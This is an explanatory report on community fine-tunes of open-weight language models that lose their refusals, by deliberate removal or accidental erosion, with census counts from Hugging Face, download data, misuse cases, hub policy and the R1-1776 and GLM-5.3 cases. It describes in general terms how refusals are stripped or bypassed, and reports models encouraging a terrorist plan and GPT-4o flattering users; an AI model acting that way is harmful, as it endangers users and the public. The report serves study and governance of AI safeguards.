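# Who is responsible for restoring safeguards in community fine-tunes of open-weight models

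## How open-weight models are changed and passed on, and what it means to be responsible for their safeguards

Open-weight models are AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change them. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all release language models this way, and other developers release image generators. Before release, most of them train the model to decline certain requests, such as those for instructions on making explosives. People who download a model often publish altered versions, and thousands of these no longer decline such requests. Some people removed the refusals deliberately, while others damaged them by accident when training the model for something unrelated. Who should restore the refusals is unsettled, partly because "responsible" can mean several things.

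### Weights, refusals and derivatives

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. The larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has about 117 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the file is about 61 gibibytes, which fits on a USB stick. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then learns from worked examples to follow instructions, and is finally rewarded for the kinds of answer the developer prefers. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline certain requests. What the model learns from it is stored in the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, so there is no separate file that an owner could check or replace.

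A derivative is a model built from another model's weights. Most derivatives circulate through model hubs, websites where people upload and download models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, distinguishes four kinds of derivative in *Model Cards*, its guide for uploaders. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on new data. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when a user loads the two together. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. A quantized version stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on an ordinary computer. The term "repackaged copy" covers both quantized versions and conversions from one file format to another.

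Uploaders declare a model's parent on its description page, which the hub calls a model card. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these declarations to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's original, and only two of those, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own. The other 128 models therefore descend from the work of two modifiers, the people or organisations who change weights and publish the result. If either modifier had weakened the refusals, everything built on that fine-tune would have started from the weakened version. Descriptions also get shorter from parent to child, licences drift towards more permissive terms, sometimes departing from the parent's, and about a third of all models have no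 card.

### What survives a download

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and refusal training is only one kind. Companies that run a model as an online service also add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's request or the model's answer and block what they detect. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 politically sensitive queries to five Chinese chat services in March 2025, each in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and recorded the traffic between server and browser. Filters blocked some queries before the model answered and others afterwards. In some of the later cases, the model had complied and the server had already sent a nearly complete answer before the filter withdrew it.

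Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without that other software. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in the provider's service binds only that service, while one trained into the weights goes along with every copy and fine-tune. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial for a downloader to disable. OpenAI warns businesses adopting its open models that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products.

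Refusal training remains after a model is downloaded, but only until someone changes the weights. A more durable protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some hazardous biology. Casper and colleagues consider the evidence so far favourable to this method for whole fields of science, but discouraging for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.

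A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned everyone to the previous version, which it could do because it ran GPT-4o only as a service. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

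### Removal and erosion

An uncensored model is a derivative whose maker deliberately removed the refusal training, either by training the model further on compliant answers or by editing its weights directly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals of this kind on Hugging Face. Safety erosion is the accidental weakening of refusals when someone fine-tunes a model for another purpose. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gave early evidence that harmless, widely used training data can cause it, though such data did less damage than data chosen to do harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) collects later studies with the same result, including some on training meant to improve a model's reasoning.

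An eroded model and an uncensored one might score the same on a test of harmful requests, but their makers would react very differently to an offer of help. Suppose a clinic has fine-tuned a model to summarise patient notes and does not know that the model's refusals have weakened. The clinic has good reason to accept a safety patch, a change applied after fine-tuning to restore refusals, as long as the summaries stay accurate and the patch does not cause much over-refusal (declining harmless requests). The maker of an uncensored model would see the same patch as vandalism. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story carried by WYSU, the developer of a widely used tool for removing safeguards said that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable and that this stifles thought. He was also preparing to keep the tool available if hubs take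 such models down. Others in the story described uses that are hard to object to, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

A good free patch could therefore do much to repair erosion, but it does nothing against deliberate removal unless someone other than the modifier can apply it or withdraw the model. Erosion is also harder to find, because people don't advertise damage they haven't noticed. 10a Labs searched largely by keyword, which works for deliberate removal because people who remove refusals tend to say so.

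### One model, six pairs of hands

Calling someone responsible for a missing safeguard can mean that they are able to restore it, that they have promised to, that the law requires them to, or that they must compensate anyone harmed by its absence. These responsibilities can belong to different parties, as an invented model called Larch illustrates. Larch has 8 billion parameters, at the top of the most popular size range for uncensored models. Of 10a Labs' entries, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, because models of that size run on consumer hardware.

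Alder, an imaginary company, is Larch's original developer. It has the refusal data and expertise to publish a more robust version of Larch next month, but it cannot alter copies that other people have already downloaded. It probably promises little. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found an acceptable-use policy for only 21.2% of them. Such policies restrict what users may do but do not commit the developer to repairs. OpenAI writes of its open models that "other stakeholders will also make and implement their own decisions" about safety.

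Chae and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act and California's frontier-AI statute require disclosure of safety risks mainly for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU and 10<sup>26</sup> in California. If Alder trained Larch on 15 trillion tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a fourteenth of the EU threshold.

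Mira, a programmer, fine-tunes Larch on several thousand customer-service conversations from a furniture shop. She checks that the model's answers are polite and correct, but not how it responds to dangerous requests, and the fine-tuning has made it less likely to refuse them. No one is better placed to fix this than Mira, because she has the original weights and the new data and has not yet published anything, but she has not promised anyone that she will fix it. In Europe, whether the law treats her as the maker of a new model depends on how much computing power she used to change it, which was one machine for one afternoon.

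A redistributor then compresses Mira's model so that it runs on a laptop. This is ordinary and useful work, which Hugging Face recommends to authors to help users with limited computing power. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three organisations specialising in repackaging accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. The redistributor could test Larch's refusals before converting it, but has not promised to and, with hundreds of models in the queue, probably will not. 10a Labs found that only 24% of producers of uncensored models also redistribute them, and saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. So if Mira discovers the erosion and repairs her own version, the compressed copies stay unrepaired until the redistributor converts the model again.

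The hub stores both versions. It can delete them, attach a warning or restrict access, and any promise to do so would most likely be in its terms of service. It does not have Mira's training data and could not realistically repair each of two million models. An uploader like Mira can name a newer version in the old model's description, and Hugging Face then shows a link to it on the old model's page, where people who come back can find the repair.

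Next a small company, the deployer, picks the compressed copy for a homework app because it is fast. The deployer cannot easily retrain a compressed model, but it can put a filter around it or choose another one, and only the deployer knows that the users are fourteen. One government standard does place the duty on the deployer. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, tells service providers who install models on people's devices to fix security vulnerabilities promptly, for example by pushing patches to the device. However, ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that the standard is only recommended and so is not legally binding.

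The last person in the chain is a pupil who asks the app for help with something dangerous and gets it. The pupil did not know the refusal was missing and could not have restored it. Yet the pupil or someone nearby suffers the injury, and bears the loss unless a court or an insurer shifts it to a party further up the chain. Casper and colleagues observe that long supply chains make accountability harder to determine, and here five parties could each blame another.

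If Mira had removed the refusals deliberately, she would still be the person most able to restore them, but nobody could expect her to. In practice, the job would fall to the hub and the deployer. If a user downloaded her model straight to a laptop, there would be no deployer, and so no filter unless the user installed one.

### R1-1776: safeguard or censorship?

People don't always agree that lost refusals were worth having, as they would in the story of Larch. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Perplexity, an American search company, then published a fine-tune of it called *R1 1776*. The model card gives the purpose as removing "Chinese Communist Party censorship" and uses the word "uncensored" as praise. As the modifier, Perplexity deliberately trained out behaviour that the original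 developer had put in, and it presented the result as a repair.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran R1 privately, away from DeepSeek's service, and found that the behaviour persisted, so it was in the weights. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that triggered it. Only 2.7% of the responses were outright refusals. In the rest, the model skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China.

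Chinese regulators would regard a Chinese deployer that replaced R1 with R1-1776 as having removed a safeguard. The Chinese standard lists incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image as content risks, alongside the promotion of terrorism and obscenity. Providers are to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, covering every risk on the list. DeepSeek helped draft the standard. It took effect only in November 2025, but Ablove and colleagues quote an earlier regulation under which AI services must "uphold the core socialist values".

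Researchers have looked for a test that would separate the two without relying on anyone's politics. Naseh and colleagues call a refusal "global" censorship if R1 and its rivals all decline the request, and "local" censorship if only R1 does. In their test of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China, an OpenAI model also declined around 83%, because many were harmful requests with a political setting. But the models they used to filter prompts all came from American companies, so the test measures departure from American practice, which is not quite the same as censorship.

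Liu and colleagues used a better design, changing only the country that a request concerned. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. A refusal based on the harm in a request should not depend on the country. They also found more refusals of requests about organising people than of requests about voicing opinions, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The experiment cannot establish whether regulation, training data or some other choice by the developers produced the pattern, but it is good evidence that these refusals depend on something other than danger to the public.

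That supports Perplexity's description of what it removed, but it is less clear whether anything else was lost. Perplexity tested R1-1776 on more than a thousand examples covering sensitive subjects, using human annotators and other models as judges, and confirmed that its mathematics and reasoning had not deteriorated. The model card reports no test of whether the model still declines requests for weapons or malware, although research since 2023 on the erosion of safeguards gave good reason to run one. The card also lists 25 derivatives that others have made from R1-1776, twelve of them quantized. Anyone who wanted to restore safeguards in those copies would have to choose which of R1's refusals to bring back, because a patch that imitated the original model would also restore its stock statements about China.

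## How many models on Hugging Face have lost their safeguards, and how much they are used

R1-1776 and its 25 derivatives are a small fraction of the models on Hugging Face that have lost their safeguards. 10a Labs estimates that by early March 2026 the hub had roughly 12,000 language models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, about two-thirds of them repackaged copies. These 12,000 models are less than 1% of the two million or more on the hub. Other researchers' figures differ mainly because they counted different things. How much people use these models is far less certain, because download figures record requests to a server and nobody can observe a model running on a private computer.

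### The 10a Labs census

10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything published by 15 accounts already known for publishing uncensored models. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classed 3,471 as original uncensored models, 8,164 as repackaged copies, 547 as merges and 178 as harmful training datasets. The other 5,367, or 30%, were false matches.

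That makes about 2.4 copies per original (8,164 divided by 3,471), but the number varies widely. Other accounts have made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9.

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of original uncensored models, 61% of whom had published only one. Copying is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies (2,905, 936 and 364). The busiest account describes itself as a team, runs a semi-automated process and takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussion threads so far.

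Output jumped after November 2025, when a free tool appeared that automates the removal of refusals. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), using data to the end of August, had found that growth was slowing. In early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals, or roughly 180 a month. The remaining 155 or so are still well above the old rate. Some of them may also have been made with the tool, since 21% of all originals carry no sign of how they were produced. The old rate is also a 22-month average, so output may already have been rising before the tool appeared. Automation was probably the main cause of the jump, but there may have been others.

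Nobody at 10a Labs checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the census has no known error rate. The closest evidence is from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which Meta's Llama 3.3 did a similar sorting task with 85% accuracy on models the researchers had already labelled. GPT-5 is a stronger model, but even a 5% error rate would misclassify nearly 900 candidates. 10a Labs also doesn't report testing whether the models it counted comply with harmful requests.

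### Why the counts differ

There are four other counts. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models, and Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which the hub stores models. In May 2026, the NPR story carried by WYSU reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models made by editing the weights directly, compared with about 600 in 2024. The story also cited a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that models made this way outnumber those made by other methods. In September, NCITE (2026) reported more than 5,000 models made this way, up from none in 2023.

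| Source | Data up to | What the figure covers | Repackaged copies | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models whose refusals someone deliberately removed | Counted separately | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, whether or not they ever had any | Included | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match keywords linked to removal | Included | 8,608 |
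| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed under the name of one removal method | Apparently included | Over 6,000 |

Copies explain most of the gap between the first two rows. Of Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models, 8,647 are compressed versions of other models, which leaves 2,951. Adding copies and merges to 10a Labs' originals gives 12,182, only 5% more than Lin and colleagues' total. The totals are this close partly by luck, because Lin and colleagues included models from as early as March 2022 and their data stop before the automated tool appeared.

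Lin and colleagues also used a broader definition and a different method. They collected 17,104 models, mostly by keyword, and linked each to its parent models and training data. They then labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, and trained a program to classify the rest from their descriptions and the models and datasets linked to them. The program can therefore classify a model as uncensored when its description doesn't mention safeguards but names a toxic dataset. It agreed with 99% of the labels, compared with 74% for keyword matching alone. However, the labels came from makers' tags and descriptions, so the test could not show whether those descriptions were true. In one error, the program classified a small official Llama model as uncensored because its description warned of unpredictable output, although Meta had trained the model for safety.

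Sokhansanj identified models by keywords in their names, tags or descriptions, including "roleplay" and "jailbreak". Further filtering removed image generators, speech systems and similar models, but not language models that still refused harmful requests. A role-play model with its refusals intact would therefore count, and so might one advertised as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals). If false matches were as common as in the 10a Labs search, about 6,000 of the 8,608 models would remain, but this is a rough guess because the two keyword lists differ.

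The NPR and NCITE figures leave out models that their makers retrained to comply. Neither organisation explains how it counted, so there is no way to tell why the later figure is lower. None of the five counts was designed to find models with accidentally weakened refusals, and the number of such models could be larger or smaller than any of them.

### How the models behave

A label in a model's name is weak evidence of what the model will do, and two of the studies tested models directly. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, counting partial compliance as compliance. 10a Labs quotes an overall figure of 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier preprint. GPT-5 judged the answers, and it matched Sokhansanj's own judgment of whether a model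 had complied in 99.7% of 300 cases.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but neither average is a reliable estimate for the whole hub. Sokhansanj chose the 20 modified models by taking a large, recent model from each family that would run on local hardware, so they are not a random sample. One of the five "unmodified" models was DeepSeek's fine-tune of an Alibaba model. It complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some of the requests also tested rules particular to Chinese law, such as those on social stability. Answering these is unsafe only in the sense that removing DeepSeek's stock statements from R1 was unsafe. The difference was clearest for requests for harmful instructions, including phishing scripts, where unmodified models complied with almost none and modified models with more than three-quarters.

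The size of a modified model made little difference to how often it complied. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, so a person with an ordinary computer does not have to use one that refuses more often.

Lin and colleagues tested 106 models on 55 harmful questions. The 84 models they had classed as uncensored answered 69% of the time, and the other 22 answered 23% of the time. A program counted a response as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so nonsense would count as compliance. As a check, two language models rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The uncensored group averaged above 4 and the other group below 2. The tests suggest that the label "uncensored" is usually accurate, though many of these models still refuse a fair number of requests.

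### What downloads measure

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which comes to about 179 million for the 11,598 models without safeguards. A few popular models account for most of the downloads. The ten most downloaded had 85 million, or 47%, and another 15 had more than a million each, so 25 models make up at least 56% of the total. Most models were downloaded far less, with 92% having no more than 10,000 downloads each.

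The top ten are also a poor guide to the deliberate removal of safeguards. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, is first with 20 million downloads. It is a base model, trained to predict text but not further trained in how to respond to people. According to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1*, it has no moderation mechanisms for that reason. The company's own version trained to follow instructions is second, and a later release of that version is third. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B Instruct v01* presents the second-ranked model as a quick demonstration, also without moderation mechanisms.

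Four more of the ten, with 30 million downloads in total, are early models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. No one removed refusals from these models, which never had any. EleutherAI says the core function of its GPT-Neo models is to take a string of text and predict what comes next. It warns that they may produce socially unacceptable text because their training data contained profanity and abuse.

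Hugging Face's staff made two others, which come closer to deliberate removal. The *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* records that the team took the "in-built alignment" out of the training data because the resulting model scored better on a test and was more helpful. The team did the same for a coding assistant, according to the *Model Card for StarChat-β*, and warned in both cases that the model was likely to generate problematic text. But the team removed refusals from the data, not from a model that had already learned them. Zephyr was built on Mistral 7B, which had no refusals to remove. The last of the ten is a role-play chatbot that hobbyists built on an EleutherAI model.

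So none of the ten is a model that refused harmful requests until someone trained it not to. Seven are original developers' own releases, which account for 40% of the 179 million downloads. These seven had no safeguards to restore, although a developer or deployer could add some for the first time. When Lin and colleagues ranked the same models by "likes", which users give to show approval, R1-1776 came second, with 2,167 likes for a change that many of those users would call a repair.

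Without the top ten, the average falls to about 8,100 downloads. Sokhansanj, whose keyword search missed most of the official releases, found an even lower average of about 5,500, based on 43.1 million downloads across the 7,771 repositories with data. One ordinary Alibaba model had 38.4 million downloads at the time, almost as many as all of those repositories combined.

Even these figures count file requests rather than people. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub adds a download each time someone requests certain files, by default a small settings file. Requests that only ask for information about the file count too, so a program that checked it once a day would add 365 downloads a year without anyone using the model. Download counts for repackaged copies can be inflated further, because one repository often contains several compressed versions and the hub counts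 each file. Someone who takes the whole repository registers as several downloads, though Hugging Face says most users take only one file. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the totals are "not deduplicated by user". Publishers can pay for anonymised logs and work out the number of unique downloaders of their own models, but outside researchers cannot get the logs for other publishers' models.

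Download counts can also understate use. Some repositories hide their download counts, and people can share files without going through the hub. A single download can also serve many people. Lin and colleagues traced one erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users to two uncensored models that the operator had renamed.

There is little evidence of how models are used after they are downloaded. A model on someone's own computer works without an internet connection, so neither its developer nor the hub receives the prompts, and NCITE notes that police cannot trace them either. Online services would be easier to study, but Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. If that marketplace is typical, most use of uncensored models cannot be measured.

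### Applications and misuse

Public software shows only part of how these models are used. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored language model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as openly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as "ambiguous". It had no category for harmless applications, although 16% of the 1,643 applications process documents and 37% are general chatbots.

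Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals spent a week reading 1,045 GitHub projects that mentioned uncensored models by name. They identified 229 applications and judged 14 of them, or 6%, to be built for malicious purposes. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and the researchers described most of the rest as benign. 10a Labs's share may be higher because it also searched for types of application, which could favour projects that advertise a harmful purpose, and because no human checked its classifications. Its data are also newer, and misuse may have grown. The 25% suggests that hundreds of people publish such tools, but it is less useful as a measure of what uncensored models are used for.

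Few of these applications have a large following. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of about seven each. Two hacking tools from one account had 201 and 25 stars.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the automated removal tool appeared, so a larger supply of originals did not start it. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Ollama, a program with its own model registry that lets people install a model with one command, though the coincidence in timing does not prove the cause. One family of uncensored models available through Ollama powers 30% of the applications. Most developers seem to use whichever model is easiest to install.

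Lin and colleagues also confirmed 52 commercial websites that ran on models they had classed as uncensored. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers treated both as cybercrime, which is hard to justify for role-play between adults, although users of the service with 14,000 members had reportedly shared prompts involving child sexual abuse. The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Some advertised services, and others gave instructions for building them.

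Reports of individual misuse are few and hard to verify. In one example from NPR, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help making scam calls received a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. Neither case shows that a crime succeeded because a model's refusals were missing.

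On 1 September 2026, NCITE let members of the US Congress and their staff question such models at a demonstration in Washington. One model gave a staff member a step-by-step plan for a terrorist attack and, when asked whether to go ahead, replied, "Yes, you should." Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that encouragement worried him more than information, because an isolated person might act on it. The demonstration is good evidence that the models will do this if asked, but private use conceals how often anyone asks.

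### Deleting an original leaves its copies

When a redistributor repackages a model, Hugging Face stores the result as separate files under the redistributor's account, so deleting the original does not affect the copies. If the producer with 192 originals deleted them all, about 1,800 copies would remain on the hub. Repairing the originals would not change the copies either, as with Mira's fine-tune of Larch.

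Copies also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found a third of their 11,598 models on at least one of five other platforms, including the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope. Among 10a Labs' GitHub applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Commercial models are copied too. After one company commissioned an uncensored model for its paid service, other accounts published 73 copies of it.

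After 10a Labs collected its data, the redistributor with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face, along with all of its models. 10a Labs writes that those models persist as copies elsewhere, but gives no count. Copies remain after an original disappears because of how the hub stores them. A copy survives the loss of its own redistributor only if someone else has copied it too, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

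That one departure removed 11% of all the copies in the census, which shows how much depends on a few accounts. Removing an equal share of the originals would require action against many more people. Downloads are also concentrated. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts provided 60.6% of them and 20 provided 85.8%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the top 5% of accounts. That cannot be right, because the top 5% would be about 65 accounts, and the top 20 alone provided more.) 10a Labs concludes that redistributors are the narrowest point in the supply.

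It is less clear how much people use compressed models. Sokhansanj found that they made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of tracked downloads, which suggests that people mostly download full-size versions. Yet Sokhansanj also attributes 21.5% of all downloads to the account that 10a Labs identifies as the busiest redistributor. The two findings are hard to reconcile, which may be partly because not all compressed files are labelled as compressed.

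Redistributors would also be easier to replace than the concentration suggests. Compressing a model takes no special skill, and Hugging Face offers a free service that does it. Hugging Face also couldn't close the largest accounts without removing many other models. The third-largest redistributor is a student who has published more than 26,000 repackaged models, of which 10a Labs classed 364 as uncensored. Closing the student's account would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one.

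## What Hugging Face's rules require, and the removal of a model sold for cyberattacks

Hugging Face can delete any model it stores, but its published rules do not expressly require uploaders to keep a model's refusals or restore lost ones. Its content policy bans content designed for certain harms, and a model that simply answers every question may not fall under that ban. In early October 2026, the company removed a derivative model marketed for offensive hacking. It left similar models up and did not explain why it treated them differently.

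### What the policy bans

Anyone who uses the hub accepts its policies as part of Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), a binding contract. The current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026.

Much of the policy concerns harm to people. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists harassment, hate speech, terrorist content, any sexual content involving minors, and sexual content made without explicit consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* quotes a passage that adds fraudulent and deceptive content, such as phishing and scams. The computer security clause, copied in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access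 to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

These bans are easier to apply to text, images and programs than to models. A phishing email is plainly deceptive content, but a model that would write one on request doesn't contain the email. The terms define content broadly enough to include model weights, but leave unclear whether a model breaks the rules because of what it could produce.

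Hugging Face has kept the discretion to decide such cases as they arise. A clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* lets the company moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, with consent as "a core value". Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that consent concerns what users see and how the hub's content represents people's identities. That helps in judging a model that makes images of a real person, but it offers little guidance on a language model that explains how to break into a server.

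### What uploaders must do before posting

Only one rule in the policy requires uploaders to guard against misuse before posting. They must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use what they post, particularly a model, to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material.

Hugging Face adopted the rule under pressure from Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, which had warned the company that Australians were using models from the hub to make child sexual exploitation material. In November 2025, eSafety (2025) compared model hubs to app stores and announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms. The new wording closely follows the regulator's guidance, which appears in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026). If Hugging Face learns that an uploader has broken the rule, it must act, or eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.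 The policy is dated seven months before the announcement, so Hugging Face either made the change well before eSafety publicised it or did not update the date.

This is the closest the policy comes to requiring refusals. Training a language model to refuse requests for terrorist propaganda is an obvious way to reduce the risk that it will produce any. Someone who removes every refusal and adds nothing in their place has arguably broken the rule, and on that reading thousands of models on the hub break it. But the policy does not define "appropriate steps", which could also mean a warning or a restriction on who may download the model. Hugging Face does not seem to enforce the strict reading. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the hub had more than 6,500 models with tags advertising that their safeguards had been removed.

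Even the strict reading would cover only terrorism and child abuse, not malware, fraud or chemical weapons made for other purposes. The rule also applies before upload, so it does not require anyone to repair a model that is already public. Mira, who weakened Larch's refusals without noticing, might have had to test how her fine-tune handled terrorism and child abuse before she posted it, but she would not have had to test anything else.

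Uploaders have two other ways to limit harm, both generally optional. They can add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes as a way to spare people violent and sexual content they did not ask for. The tag changes what visitors see on the page but does not change the model. Lin and colleagues found a warning label on only 16.5% of the models they classed as uncensored. Uploaders can also gate a model, so that people must accept conditions before downloading the files. A gate may deter casual visitors, but anyone who downloads the files can share them.

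In at least one case, Hugging Face has asked the owner of an application running on its site to add safeguards. After several reports about the app's content, a staff member, no-mad, told the owner in *Illegal or restricted content* that the provider of a service is responsible for keeping it within the law and the hub's guidelines. The employee asked the owner to "put some guardrails in place" and warned of further steps if nothing changed. The owner was a deployer and could add a filter that applied to every user, which a modifier who only publishes weights cannot do.

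### Reports, appeals and who bears the blame

Users can flag a model they think breaks the rules. In a 2023 announcement, Hugging Face said it prefers to let users and uploaders settle conflicts in open discussion, with staff stepping in only when necessary. This could work well for a missing credit or a misleading description, but it is poorly suited to an uncensored model, because the uploader and the people who download it usually want the refusals gone, and the people at risk are not in the discussion.

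If staff step in, they can remove the model, disable access to it or close the account. The uploader can then complain by email or take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, according to ConductAtlas. The uploader may have weak grounds for a complaint, since the terms let Hugging Face remove content at its "sole discretion" if it has a concern.

The terms also try to shift the consequences of a bad upload to the uploader. Uploaders are "solely responsible" for what they upload and agree to cover claims against Hugging Face that arise from it, except in cases of the company's own fraud or gross negligence. Hugging Face caps its own liability at $50 for free services in most circumstances. The contract divides costs between the company and its users, but other people harmed by an upload have not agreed to its terms.

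Under Hugging Face's terms, anyone who makes a model public grants every other user a perpetual licence to copy and modify it through the hub. If the uploader later closes their account, Hugging Face will try to delete the uploader's files within 90 days but will not delete other users' copies.

### GPT-4chan, the early precedent

Hugging Face faced a similar dispute before it had a policy covering such cases. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published GPT-4chan, an EleutherAI model fine-tuned on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. Kilcher had also used automated accounts to post the model's output on the board without telling its users.

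Hugging Face first disabled the model's one-click deployment feature and the box on its page where visitors could try it, but left the weights available. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, criticised the posting experiment but saw research value in the model. Staff later blocked access altogether, and some users objected.

GPT-4chan had not lost any refusals, because its base model never had any. Hugging Face was reacting to what Kilcher had trained the model to write and how he had used it. The company later described its approach in similar terms in its newsletter on ethical openness, which lists a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it as the main aspects to consider. Moderators have less evidence for judging an ordinary uncensored model, because its training data may be harmless and the hub usually cannot see how people use it.

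### GLM-5.3 and the derivative that Hugging Face removed

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI. Z.ai specifically trained it to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai considered the model risky enough to withhold its weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It gave early access only to selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company then released all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence. That licence doesn't limit how people use or change a model.

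GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone modified the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 also built working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and in a separate set of tests it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed, as Stokel-Walker summarised the results. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had separately assessed the model twelve days earlier and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

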